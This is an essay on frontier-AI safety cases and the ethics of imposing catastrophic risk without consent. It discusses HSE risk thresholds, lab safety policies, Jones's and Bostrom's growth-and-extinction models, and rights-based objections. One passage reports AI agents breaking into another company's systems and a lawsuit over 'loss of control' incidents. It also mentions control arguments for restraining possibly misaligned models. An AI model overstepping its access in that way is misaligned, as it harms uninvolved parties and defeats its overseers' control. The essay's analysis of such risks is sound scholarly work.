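# Whether a safety case can justify imposing catastrophic risk on people who have not consented

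## What a safety case claims and who bears the remaining risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil installations and railways have written such arguments for decades, usually to persuade a regulator. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

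Even a very good safety case leaves some probability of disaster. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards claimed in the case, and a risk-bearer is anyone exposed to it. If the system is a frontier model and the disaster is a global catastrophe, the risk-bearers include everyone alive. Most of them have neither been asked about the risk nor agreed to it. Whether a sound safety case can still justify imposing it depends on ethics and political authority as much as on engineering.

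### The parts of the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective, or top claim, defines "safe enough", typically as a limit on the probability of some level of harm. The arguments break the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. The evidence (test results, expert judgements, mathematical models, records of procedures) supports the sub-claims. The scope states which version of the system, users and safeguards the case applies to, and for how long.

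The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments". A company that has run every test on a checklist can prove that it was diligent, but to have a safety case it must also explain why passing those tests makes a disaster improbable.

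Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use online. The top claim is that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not do such damage even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable the model might become after release. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the system improves beyond that, the developer must prepare a new case. The sketch is an illustration, and they do not claim that a case built this way would be good enough.

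### British regulation and the meaning of "safe enough"

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because the rules gave firms little reason to study comprehensively how their own plants might fail. In nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail, the operator must now make its own argument that its system is safe, and a regulator must approve that argument before granting a licence to build or operate.

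The regulator must then decide how much risk to allow. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. The scheme goes back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and HSE rules them out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom, and are small enough that people treat them as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks are in between. People put up with them for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, on condition that someone has assessed them properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

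ALARP requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a chemical works exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year in total. A new valve would halve that, preventing 0.005 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit purposes, which makes the valve worth about £5,000 a year. If the valve cost £8,000 a year, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would let the operator refuse it, but ALARP would require the operator to fit it. The operator could still refuse a valve that cost £500,000 a year. Even in the bottom region, operators must take any reasonably practicable precaution.

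HSE also put numbers on the boundaries. Risks of death up to 1 in a million per year are broadly acceptable. The limit of tolerable risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a danger by someone else "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers 1 in a million very low because it estimates that people already face a risk of death of about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime, which is ten thousand times higher. It insists that the figures are guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense.

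This scheme combines two moral ideas. The upper limit reflects what HSE calls an equity-based criterion: everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefit to others. Below the limit, the regulator applies a utility-based criterion, comparing the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent. Much of the philosophical dispute about risk is over which criterion should apply, and where.

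Consent enters the British scheme only indirectly. A risk counts as tolerable when people in general accept that sort of risk for a benefit, and HSE consults interested parties on where to set the limits. No single neighbour of the plant has a veto. Judging what is "in the wider interest of society" also requires a body with the standing to say what that interest is, which in Britain is a public regulator answerable to ministers. AI safety cases so far have no obvious counterpart to that regulator.

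### How AI developers took up the method

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed framework for making safety cases for advanced AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%", while a system operates in a stated setting for a stated time. The system includes the models and the staff and monitoring software around them. The developer lists the outcomes it must rule out, defends its assumptions about the setting, splits the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part, and then looks at how the parts might interact.

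Clymer and colleagues (2024) sort the available arguments into four kinds and expect developers to move through them as models improve. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause one if left unrestricted, but its restrictions would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause one but reliably won't. In a deference argument, humans rely on the judgement of AI advisors that have already earned their trust. Buhl and colleagues, writing later that year, thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments but had no well-established methods for the other three.

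By 2025, AI companies had written parts of the safety case idea into their policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's own governance councils review and approve the response.

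In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in deciding whether to run the agents. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI does not claim to have reached the standard of aviation or nuclear power, and describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover this stage of training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

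OpenAI's operational rules show who would approve such a case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague of the case's writers must draft a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Everyone who can stop a training run under these rules is inside OpenAI. Outsiders affected by an incident are to hear about it as soon as possible afterwards.

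OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the processes the company has already introduced. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For instance, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports,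 though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Outside assessors make the number in a safety case's top claim more believable, but they do not decide whether to proceed or represent the people exposed to the risk. Public authorities have mostly acted only after incidents occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, reviews a plant before it starts operating.

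At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their proposal left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

### What the top claim leaves out

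Every version of the top claim, from the British plant to the frontier model, is about how much risk remains and leaves out who agreed to bear it.

Suppose two countries host identical reactors. Residents of the first debated the plan and voted for it, while the owner in the second built the plant in secret. The two safety cases could match word for word, since the probability of a meltdown is the same in both. Many people would still think the second owner had wronged its neighbours, and nothing in its safety case would address that charge.

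Agreement plays a different role in the framework of Clymer and colleagues, where a developer might have to defend the assumption that companies with permission to modify the model "will follow the terms of service". This prediction about how customers will behave counts as evidence that the risk is low, not as permission from the people who would suffer if it were wrong. A developer could add a claim about fairness or consent to its case, and proposals for "ethics assurance" arguments do something similar, but the standard method does not require it.

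OpenAI seems to accept that a low risk does not by itself settle whether to proceed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote in September 2026 that whether and how to pursue AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement must depend in part on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. If that is right, such choices seem relevant to any other release that carries a risk to everyone. A safety case could help people make those choices, but it could hardly replace them.

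### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, distinguish three parties to any decision about risk: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit, and the people who decide. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turns this model into a procedure. The analyst first identifies who holds each role, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles, and only then weighs risks against benefits, including for each individual.

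The roles of deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it are "distinct but compatible", so one person can hold all three. A mountaineer who climbs alone decides on the risk, enjoys the climb and could fall, and hardly anyone thinks she needs a safety case. A rail passenger benefits from the train and could be hurt in a crash, but has at least chosen to board. Someone who lives beside the line could be hurt by the train without travelling on it.

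When a company releases a frontier model, the decision-makers are its senior leaders and any public authority that can stop them. The beneficiaries include the company, its investors and its users, and perhaps many other people if the model speeds up medicine or science. If the worst outcome is global, everyone is a risk-bearer, including the chief executive and a farmer who has never used a computer. The farmer is a third party, meaning a risk-bearer who is neither the developer, nor a user, nor the approving authority.

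Two features of this arrangement would trouble an analyst using Hansson's roles: the people who decide stand to gain far more than most of those they expose, and billions of those exposed have no say and only a speculative share in the benefit. The decision-makers run the same risk themselves, which offers some reassurance that they are sincere but does not excuse them for imposing it on others.

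### Two questions and an example

Such a release raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is permissible on balance, given all the reasons for and against it. The second is whether the people exposed have a just complaint, meaning a justified ground for objecting that the release wrongs them.

An action can be justified even when someone it harms has a fair complaint. A fire crew that floods a family's home to save the rest of the street may be doing what it should, but the family may still have a fair objection and a claim against someone for the damage. In that case, the benefit to the street outweighs the family's complaint but does not remove it. A person has no complaint if, for example, they freely agreed to what happened or it did not wrong them.

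A safety case that shows a lower probability of catastrophe always strengthens the argument that a release is permissible, but it may not answer the complaints of the people put at risk. If they object only to the size of the danger, a small enough probability might answer them. If they object that a private company gambled with their lives without asking, a lower probability makes the gamble less serious but doesn't remove the objection.

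An invented case makes this easier to test. Suppose a developer releases a model whose residual risk is a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and suppose that its safety case is sound, so that the number is correct. Call this the example deployment. In professional risk analysis, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains, "risk" often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. Counting badness in deaths gives

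$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000 \text{ expected deaths.}$$

Each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying, because the catastrophe would kill everyone. HSE uses the same figure as the upper limit of its broadly acceptable region, and puts the yearly risk of death from electricity at about that level. The developer could truthfully tell each person on Earth that the release adds about as much to their chance of dying as a year of living with electricity.

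Two risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ greatly in how those deaths are distributed. If 8 billion people each faced an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 would almost certainly die, with a standard deviation of about 89. In the example deployment, there is a 0.999999 probability that nobody dies and a one-in-a-million probability that everybody does. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000, but the standard deviation is about 8 million. A small probability of a very large harm is called a tail risk, and it is the kind of risk that matters most in the debate about frontier AI.

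The British figure is also not directly comparable, because HSE's limit is yearly and the example deployment is a single release. If companies made ten such releases in a year, each person's risk would be about 1 in 100,000, ten times the broadly acceptable level, even though each release met the limit on its own. HSE also did not design the individual limit for an event that could kill everyone at once. It has a separate criterion for single accidents with many deaths, which applies directly only to major industrial installations. It also says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

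The illustrative thresholds in the AI literature are no more decisive. If the exposure lasted a year, the example deployment's risk would be ten times the limit in the top claim that Buhl and colleagues sketched, and a thousandth of the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention for a catastrophe in general. A 0.1% chance of everyone dying would mean 8 million expected deaths, but Clymer and colleagues want much lower thresholds for the most extreme outcomes. How much lower depends on what could justify the risk. The most direct answer is that the benefits could, if they were large enough to outweigh the deployment's 8,000 expected deaths.

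## The view that expected benefit justifies the risk

Vaccines, railways and power grids all expose people to some risk of death, and so does going without them. A government that approves a vaccine expects a few people to react badly to it, but expects more people to die of the disease if it refuses. On the expected-value view, releasing an AI model is the same kind of choice. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. HSE's utility-based criterion is similar, but HSE also sets a fixed upper limit on risk, which this view does not.

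Much of the view's appeal comes from counting the harm done by refusing the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. Some of those people would live longer if a model sped up medical research. A developer who withholds the model for safety has not asked for their consent either.

The view is also impartial, because it gives equal weight to the lives of a shareholder, a patient, and a farmer who will never use the model. If any one person could veto a release, that person's one-in-a-million risk would count for more than all the lives the model might save.

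A safety case supplies only half of this calculation. It estimates the chance of disaster, and the developer needs separate evidence for the benefits.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate $g$ for as long as society runs it. Each year of running it also carries a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, consumption has risen from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance that humanity is still alive is $e^{-\delta T}$. An imaginary planner chooses $T$ to maximise expected welfare:

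$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

Here $N$ is the population, $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and $u(c)$ is the well-being a person gets each year from consuming $c$. Being dead counts as zero well-being. Since $N$ and $\rho$ multiply everything equally, they don't affect the best choice of $T$.

One more year of AI costs each person a chance $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$, and brings extra consumption worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$. The planner should therefore continue as long as

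$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}<\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side, $v$, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so $v$ is about 6 today. He assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, which makes the right side 10. Since $v$ is below 10, starting is worthwhile, and the planner should stop once people are rich enough for $v$ to reach 10.

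How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, $\gamma$. When $\gamma=1$, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If today's consumption is 1, then $v = 6+\log c$, which reaches 10 when $\log c = 4$, or when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The planner accepts a chance of extinction over those years of $1-e^{-0.4}$, or about one in three.

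When $\gamma=2$, utility flattens much faster. Matching it to the same starting value gives $u(c)=7-1/c$. Well-being today is 6, and even infinite consumption could not raise it above 7. The value of a year of life is now $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With $\gamma=3$, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance. The planner stops this early because people who already live fairly well have a lot to lose, and under these assumptions more consumption would add little to their well-being.

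Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right side of the condition falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts, whichever of the three curves is correct.

The second model is closer to the example deployment, because society takes the whole risk once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept for various benefits.

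| Benefit of AI | $\gamma=1.01$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make far more difference than wealth when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. Extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, whereas extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

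Expected-value reasoning can therefore support great caution. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that with realistic risk aversion, a planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction and might forgo transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. Their baseline result reverses only if well-being has no upper limit. Jones himself finds that assumption unappealing because, if infinite consumption were possible, it would justify any gamble short of certain extinction.

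### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 argument starts with length of life. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. His calculations count only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach.

He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching the system carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

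$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

This comparison assumes that the only options are to launch now or never. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, Bostrom's tables put the best wait for people now alive at 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is about eight months. In both cases, his formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but each person would also have about a 2% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

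Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the two waits to 11.3 and 2.6 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to shorten the waits, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before full deployment, when safety research is likely to achieve the most.

Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, and he said in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting approach all things considered. The paper is still easy to read as a recommendation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its message as "we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

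The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing first, people could wait longer for a safer launch. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000 (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*). This is a guess, but if he is right, a calculation that counted what people want would allow much less risk than one that counts years of life.

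### When future generations count

Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two decades earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts all the people who might ever live if humanity spread beyond Earth. Each second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay takes up only a little of that time. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, removing the example deployment's one-in-a-million risk would be worth a delay of more than 1,000 years.

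*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how delay would harm people now alive through later medical breakthroughs, shorter lives and avoidable suffering. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, another essay on the forum, argues that nobody can predict consequences over a billion years well enough to justify sacrifices like these. That seems right about most policies but is less convincing about extinction, which has at least one predictable consequence, that no later generations will exist.

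In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result assumes that only the gamble can deliver those longer lives. If a safer version of the AI could deliver them 20 years later, future generations would lose almost nothing from the delay. Jones says he leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

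### What would offset 8,000 expected deaths?

If people have 40 years left on average, the example deployment's risk shortens each person's expected life by about 21 minutes. A model that lengthened the average life by half an hour would more than make up for that loss.

The benefit could also be lives saved. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), so preventing 0.013% of those deaths for one year would save 8,000 people. Many of them would be old, however, so the release looks better measured by deaths prevented than by years of life gained.

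The developer has to put a price on the risk to compare it with economic benefits. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, which puts the cost of the risk at $80 billion, or $10 per person. At the £1 million that HSE used in 2001, the same risk would cost £8 billion. The benefit of a release worth $50 billion to the world would therefore exceed the cost of the risk at HSE's figure but not at Jones's.

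Whichever measure the developer uses, it should count only the benefit beyond what the best alternative would provide. Suppose the same model could be ready in six months at half the risk. Releasing it now would cause 4,000 more expected deaths than waiting, and the only benefit that can be weighed against those deaths is what people gain from having the model six months earlier. A developer could easily make a release look justified by crediting it with all the benefits the model will ever bring.

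These prices would be the same if the release were certain to kill exactly 8,000 people. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse. Including future generations in the calculation is one way to reflect that, and it greatly increases the expected loss. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size, with people living to 80. About 100 trillion people would be born in that time, and a one-in-a-million risk to them amounts to 100 million expected lives lost.

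No ordinary commercial benefit could offset that, but a reduction in some other risk of extinction could. If the model helped humanity stop pandemics and lowered the chance of extinction from them by two in a million, the release would pass even with future generations included. The developer would then need good evidence about two very small probabilities instead of one.

### Gains to some and losses to others

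The patient in Bostrom's analogy both takes the risk of the operation and enjoys the extra years, but the world's population is not a single patient. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that one person can sensibly accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, but that utilitarians are wrong to apply this principle to a whole society, where one person may bear the loss and another receive the gain. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

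Suppose the example deployment brings $100 each to a billion users and nothing to anyone else. At $10 per person for the risk, the benefits are $100 billion and the costs $80 billion, so the release passes. But the farmer and nearly 7 billion others are each worse off by $10. No single person experiences the $20 billion surplus, and the farmer gets none of it. If everyone received an equal share of the benefits, $12.50, each person could expect to gain, and the objection would lose much of its force.

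The objection to counting only total years of life is strongest when some people are certain to die. Bostrom notes that the probability in his formula could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity killed at launch. The formula would then make it worthwhile to kill 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would compare that to surgery. Bostrom presents the formula as a first step that leaves out questions of distribution, but anyone who relies on the total alone has to explain why the killing would be wrong.

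A defender of the view can reply that refusing a technology also makes some people worse off for the sake of others. If a government blocks a model that would have led to a cancer drug, the patients who die are separate persons too, and they have lost their lives so that others could be safer. This is a good reply to the claim that the separateness of persons rules out imposing any risk. It is less successful if there is a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them, because the developer's model would kill the farmer, whereas the patient would die of cancer.

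The defender could also give extra weight to people who are badly off, so that the farmer's $10 might count for more than a user's $10. Enough small gains to users could still outweigh his loss. The extra weight also would not necessarily favour caution. Jones, like Bostrom, expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble for a much better life. That reasoning applies to the farmer only if he would share in the benefits.

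### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists often defend total-benefit reasoning with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay any compensation.

The release that benefits a billion users would pass. After subtracting $10 each for their own risk, the users gain $90 billion in total. They could pay the other 7 billion people $10 each, or $70 billion, and keep $20 billion. The release would also pass if the users kept all $90 billion and the farmer got nothing. It creates enough wealth to pay him $10, but the fact that he could have been paid gives him no reason to accept the risk.

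Another problem with measuring losses by what people would pay to avoid them is that poor people can pay less. In Jones's logarithmic case, a year of life is worth about $15,000 for someone with a tenth of average American consumption, compared with $240,000 for the average American. A test using these values would treat the farmer's death as a much smaller loss, which contradicts the impartiality that made the view attractive. Using one price for everyone, as HSE does, avoids this problem.

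Hicks responded to the lack of payment by arguing that, over many decisions, the gains and losses would spread around and most people would gain overall. This is plausible for roads and trade policy, since someone who loses a little from a new motorway may gain from a new hospital. But it requires a long series of decisions, and the catastrophe in the example deployment would end the series. It also requires the farmer to gain from some of the decisions, and if AI companies keep releasing models for customers elsewhere, he may just face the same small risk each time.

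Another defence is that the decision to go ahead should depend on the total expected benefit, net of expected harm, and that governments can deal with fairness separately through taxes and benefits. This is often reasonable within one country, but no government can tax an AI model's users in every country and pay everyone the model endangers. The developer could try to pay people before the release, but actual compensation is a different standard from the one Kaldor and Hicks proposed.

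### What happens to a complaint

On the expected-value view, the developer addresses the farmer's complaint by counting his one-in-a-million chance of death and any fear or anger that the release causes him. If the expected benefits still outweigh the expected harms, he has no just complaint, because the developer has already counted everything he stood to lose.

He can still argue that the calculation is wrong. Perhaps the developer exaggerated the benefits, valued his life at less than a user's, or ignored a safer version of the model. These could be serious objections, especially as companies have an interest in making their products look worthwhile. But if the developer corrects the mistakes and the total is still positive, these objections no longer apply.

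On this view, a complaint that has been outweighed has no remaining force. That is hard to accept in the case of the fire crew, since someone still seems to owe the flooded family something. A defender of the view can agree that paying the family is a good idea, since it spreads a loss that one household would struggle to bear and makes people more willing to cooperate with fire crews. But the view still implies that if paying had no good effects, nobody would owe the family anything.

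For someone who judges risks by their expected value, seeking consent is worthwhile only if it has benefits. Häggström, by contrast, would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. On the expected-value view, a global vote would be useful evidence of what people want and how much they fear the risk. But a developer who could get equally good evidence from a survey would not need to hold the vote unless it had other benefits.

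## The view that people have a right not to be endangered without consent

A homeowner has a right to decide who enters her garden, and only her own agreement waives it. A survey showing that most homeowners would let strangers in doesn't give a stranger permission to enter hers. If the farmer has a similar right over risks to his life, the developer cannot replace his consent with evidence about what people want, and a benefit to others may not justify imposing the risk either.

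The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a political theory on rights of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a greater total good. In the fourth chapter, he asks how these rights apply to an action that will probably hurt nobody. A right not to be killed clearly rules out shooting someone through the heart, but its implications for an action with a one-in-a-million chance of killing him are much less clear. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) points out that Nozick admitted risk poses "serious" problems for theories of natural rights.

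Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, took up the problem in her essay "Imposing Risks" (1985). In a pure risk imposition, someone exposes another person to a risk that never turns into harm. The example deployment would almost certainly be one, because the farmer comes to no harm in 999,999 cases out of a million. Anyone who thinks the developer has wronged him in those cases needs to explain how it did so without harming him.

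### What is wrong with a risk that never causes harm

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone would say that the man wronged the stranger, even though the stranger was neither hurt nor frightened.

One explanation for this right is that being put at risk is itself a harm. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, begins with cases such as a driver who speeds down a residential street where children are playing, and a doctor who operates after drinking. Finkelstein distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms", as Steigleder (2012) recounts in *Risk and Rights*. On her view, people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so the driver makes the children worse off even if he hits none of them.

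The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that people need enough safe options to plan their own lives, and that a risk can harm them by leaving them with fewer. For example, someone who lays a trap on a path takes away a hiker's option of walking there safely, even if the hiker goes another way.

Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, rejects both explanations. In one example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam. She reasonably believes that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Given her evidence, the chance of killing Adam is one in six, yet the gun could not have hurt him. On Rowe's reading, Oberdiek's account bases risk on what a reasonable person would believe. A risk of that sort exists only in Beth's mind, so it can't take a safe option away from Adam.

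Finkelstein thinks of risk as a real chance in the world, so Rowe answers her with a different case. Beth sets up a lottery machine that will fire a loaded gun at Adam if it draws ball 13 out of twenty, but a perfect predictor knows that it will draw another ball. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, because it was never going to hurt him. Steigleder reports a similar argument from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. On this argument, if a quarter of the workers who breathe a toxin will fall ill, that figure describes the group. Each worker either has the characteristics that lead to the illness or lacks them, and the risk adds nothing to that fact.

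These arguments make it doubtful that risk is a harm, but Rowe thinks Beth still wrongs Adam in both cases, because she acts as if his life were hers to gamble with. He thinks the wrong is less serious, though, than it would be if the risk were also a harm. Whether risk is a harm could also matter for compensation, since many people believe that wrongdoers owe it only to those they have harmed.

On Finkelstein's view, the developer harms the farmer on the day of the release. Oberdiek's account fits the case less well, because a trap makes only one path dangerous, whereas the release makes everything the farmer might do very slightly more dangerous. Few people would call a path unsafe because of a one-in-a-million risk. If Rowe is right, the farmer's objection must be to how the developer treated him. That objection doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens, and it may be enough to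 support a right against risk.

### The paralysis problem

If everyone has a right against every risk, and only consent can waive it, almost every ordinary action is wrong unless everyone it puts at risk has agreed to it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. A driver, for example, would need the consent of every pedestrian along her route. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) uses the example of making toast. A toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour, with a probability of perhaps one in billions, but nobody thinks the neighbour has a right against other people making toast.

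Steigleder argues that people have rights to act as well as rights to safety, and that the paralysis caused by a general ban on risk would infringe their rights to act. He therefore combines a right not to be exposed to relevant risks "without sufficient reasons" with a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. It is difficult to say which risks are permissible.

### A probability threshold

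People might have a right only against high risks. If the threshold were 1 in 500,000, a driver could impose a one-in-a-million risk on others without their consent and infringe nobody's rights. But it is hard to see why the threshold should be 1 in 500,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. McCarthy finds it far from obvious where to draw the line, or even how. A regulator like HSE can choose a round number for practical reasons and revise it later, but someone who claims that a right begins at that number has to explain why a risk just above it wrongs people and a risk just below it doesn't.

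Even a well-chosen risk threshold would treat very different actions alike. McCarthy imagines a man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. The man could get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a gun that has a million chambers and one bullet. Most people would allow the drive but forbid the game. Nozick's explanation was that roulette, unlike driving, has no social value and is not a normal and important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would not become like playing roulette if few people owned toasters, and that a cherished tradition of playing roulette on innocent people would not make it acceptable.

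A threshold also gives people an incentive to spread risk around. In another of McCarthy's examples, a man wants to avoid paying for the safe disposal of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between those two figures, he infringes a right only by using the pond, even though using the river causes 100,000 times as many expected deaths.

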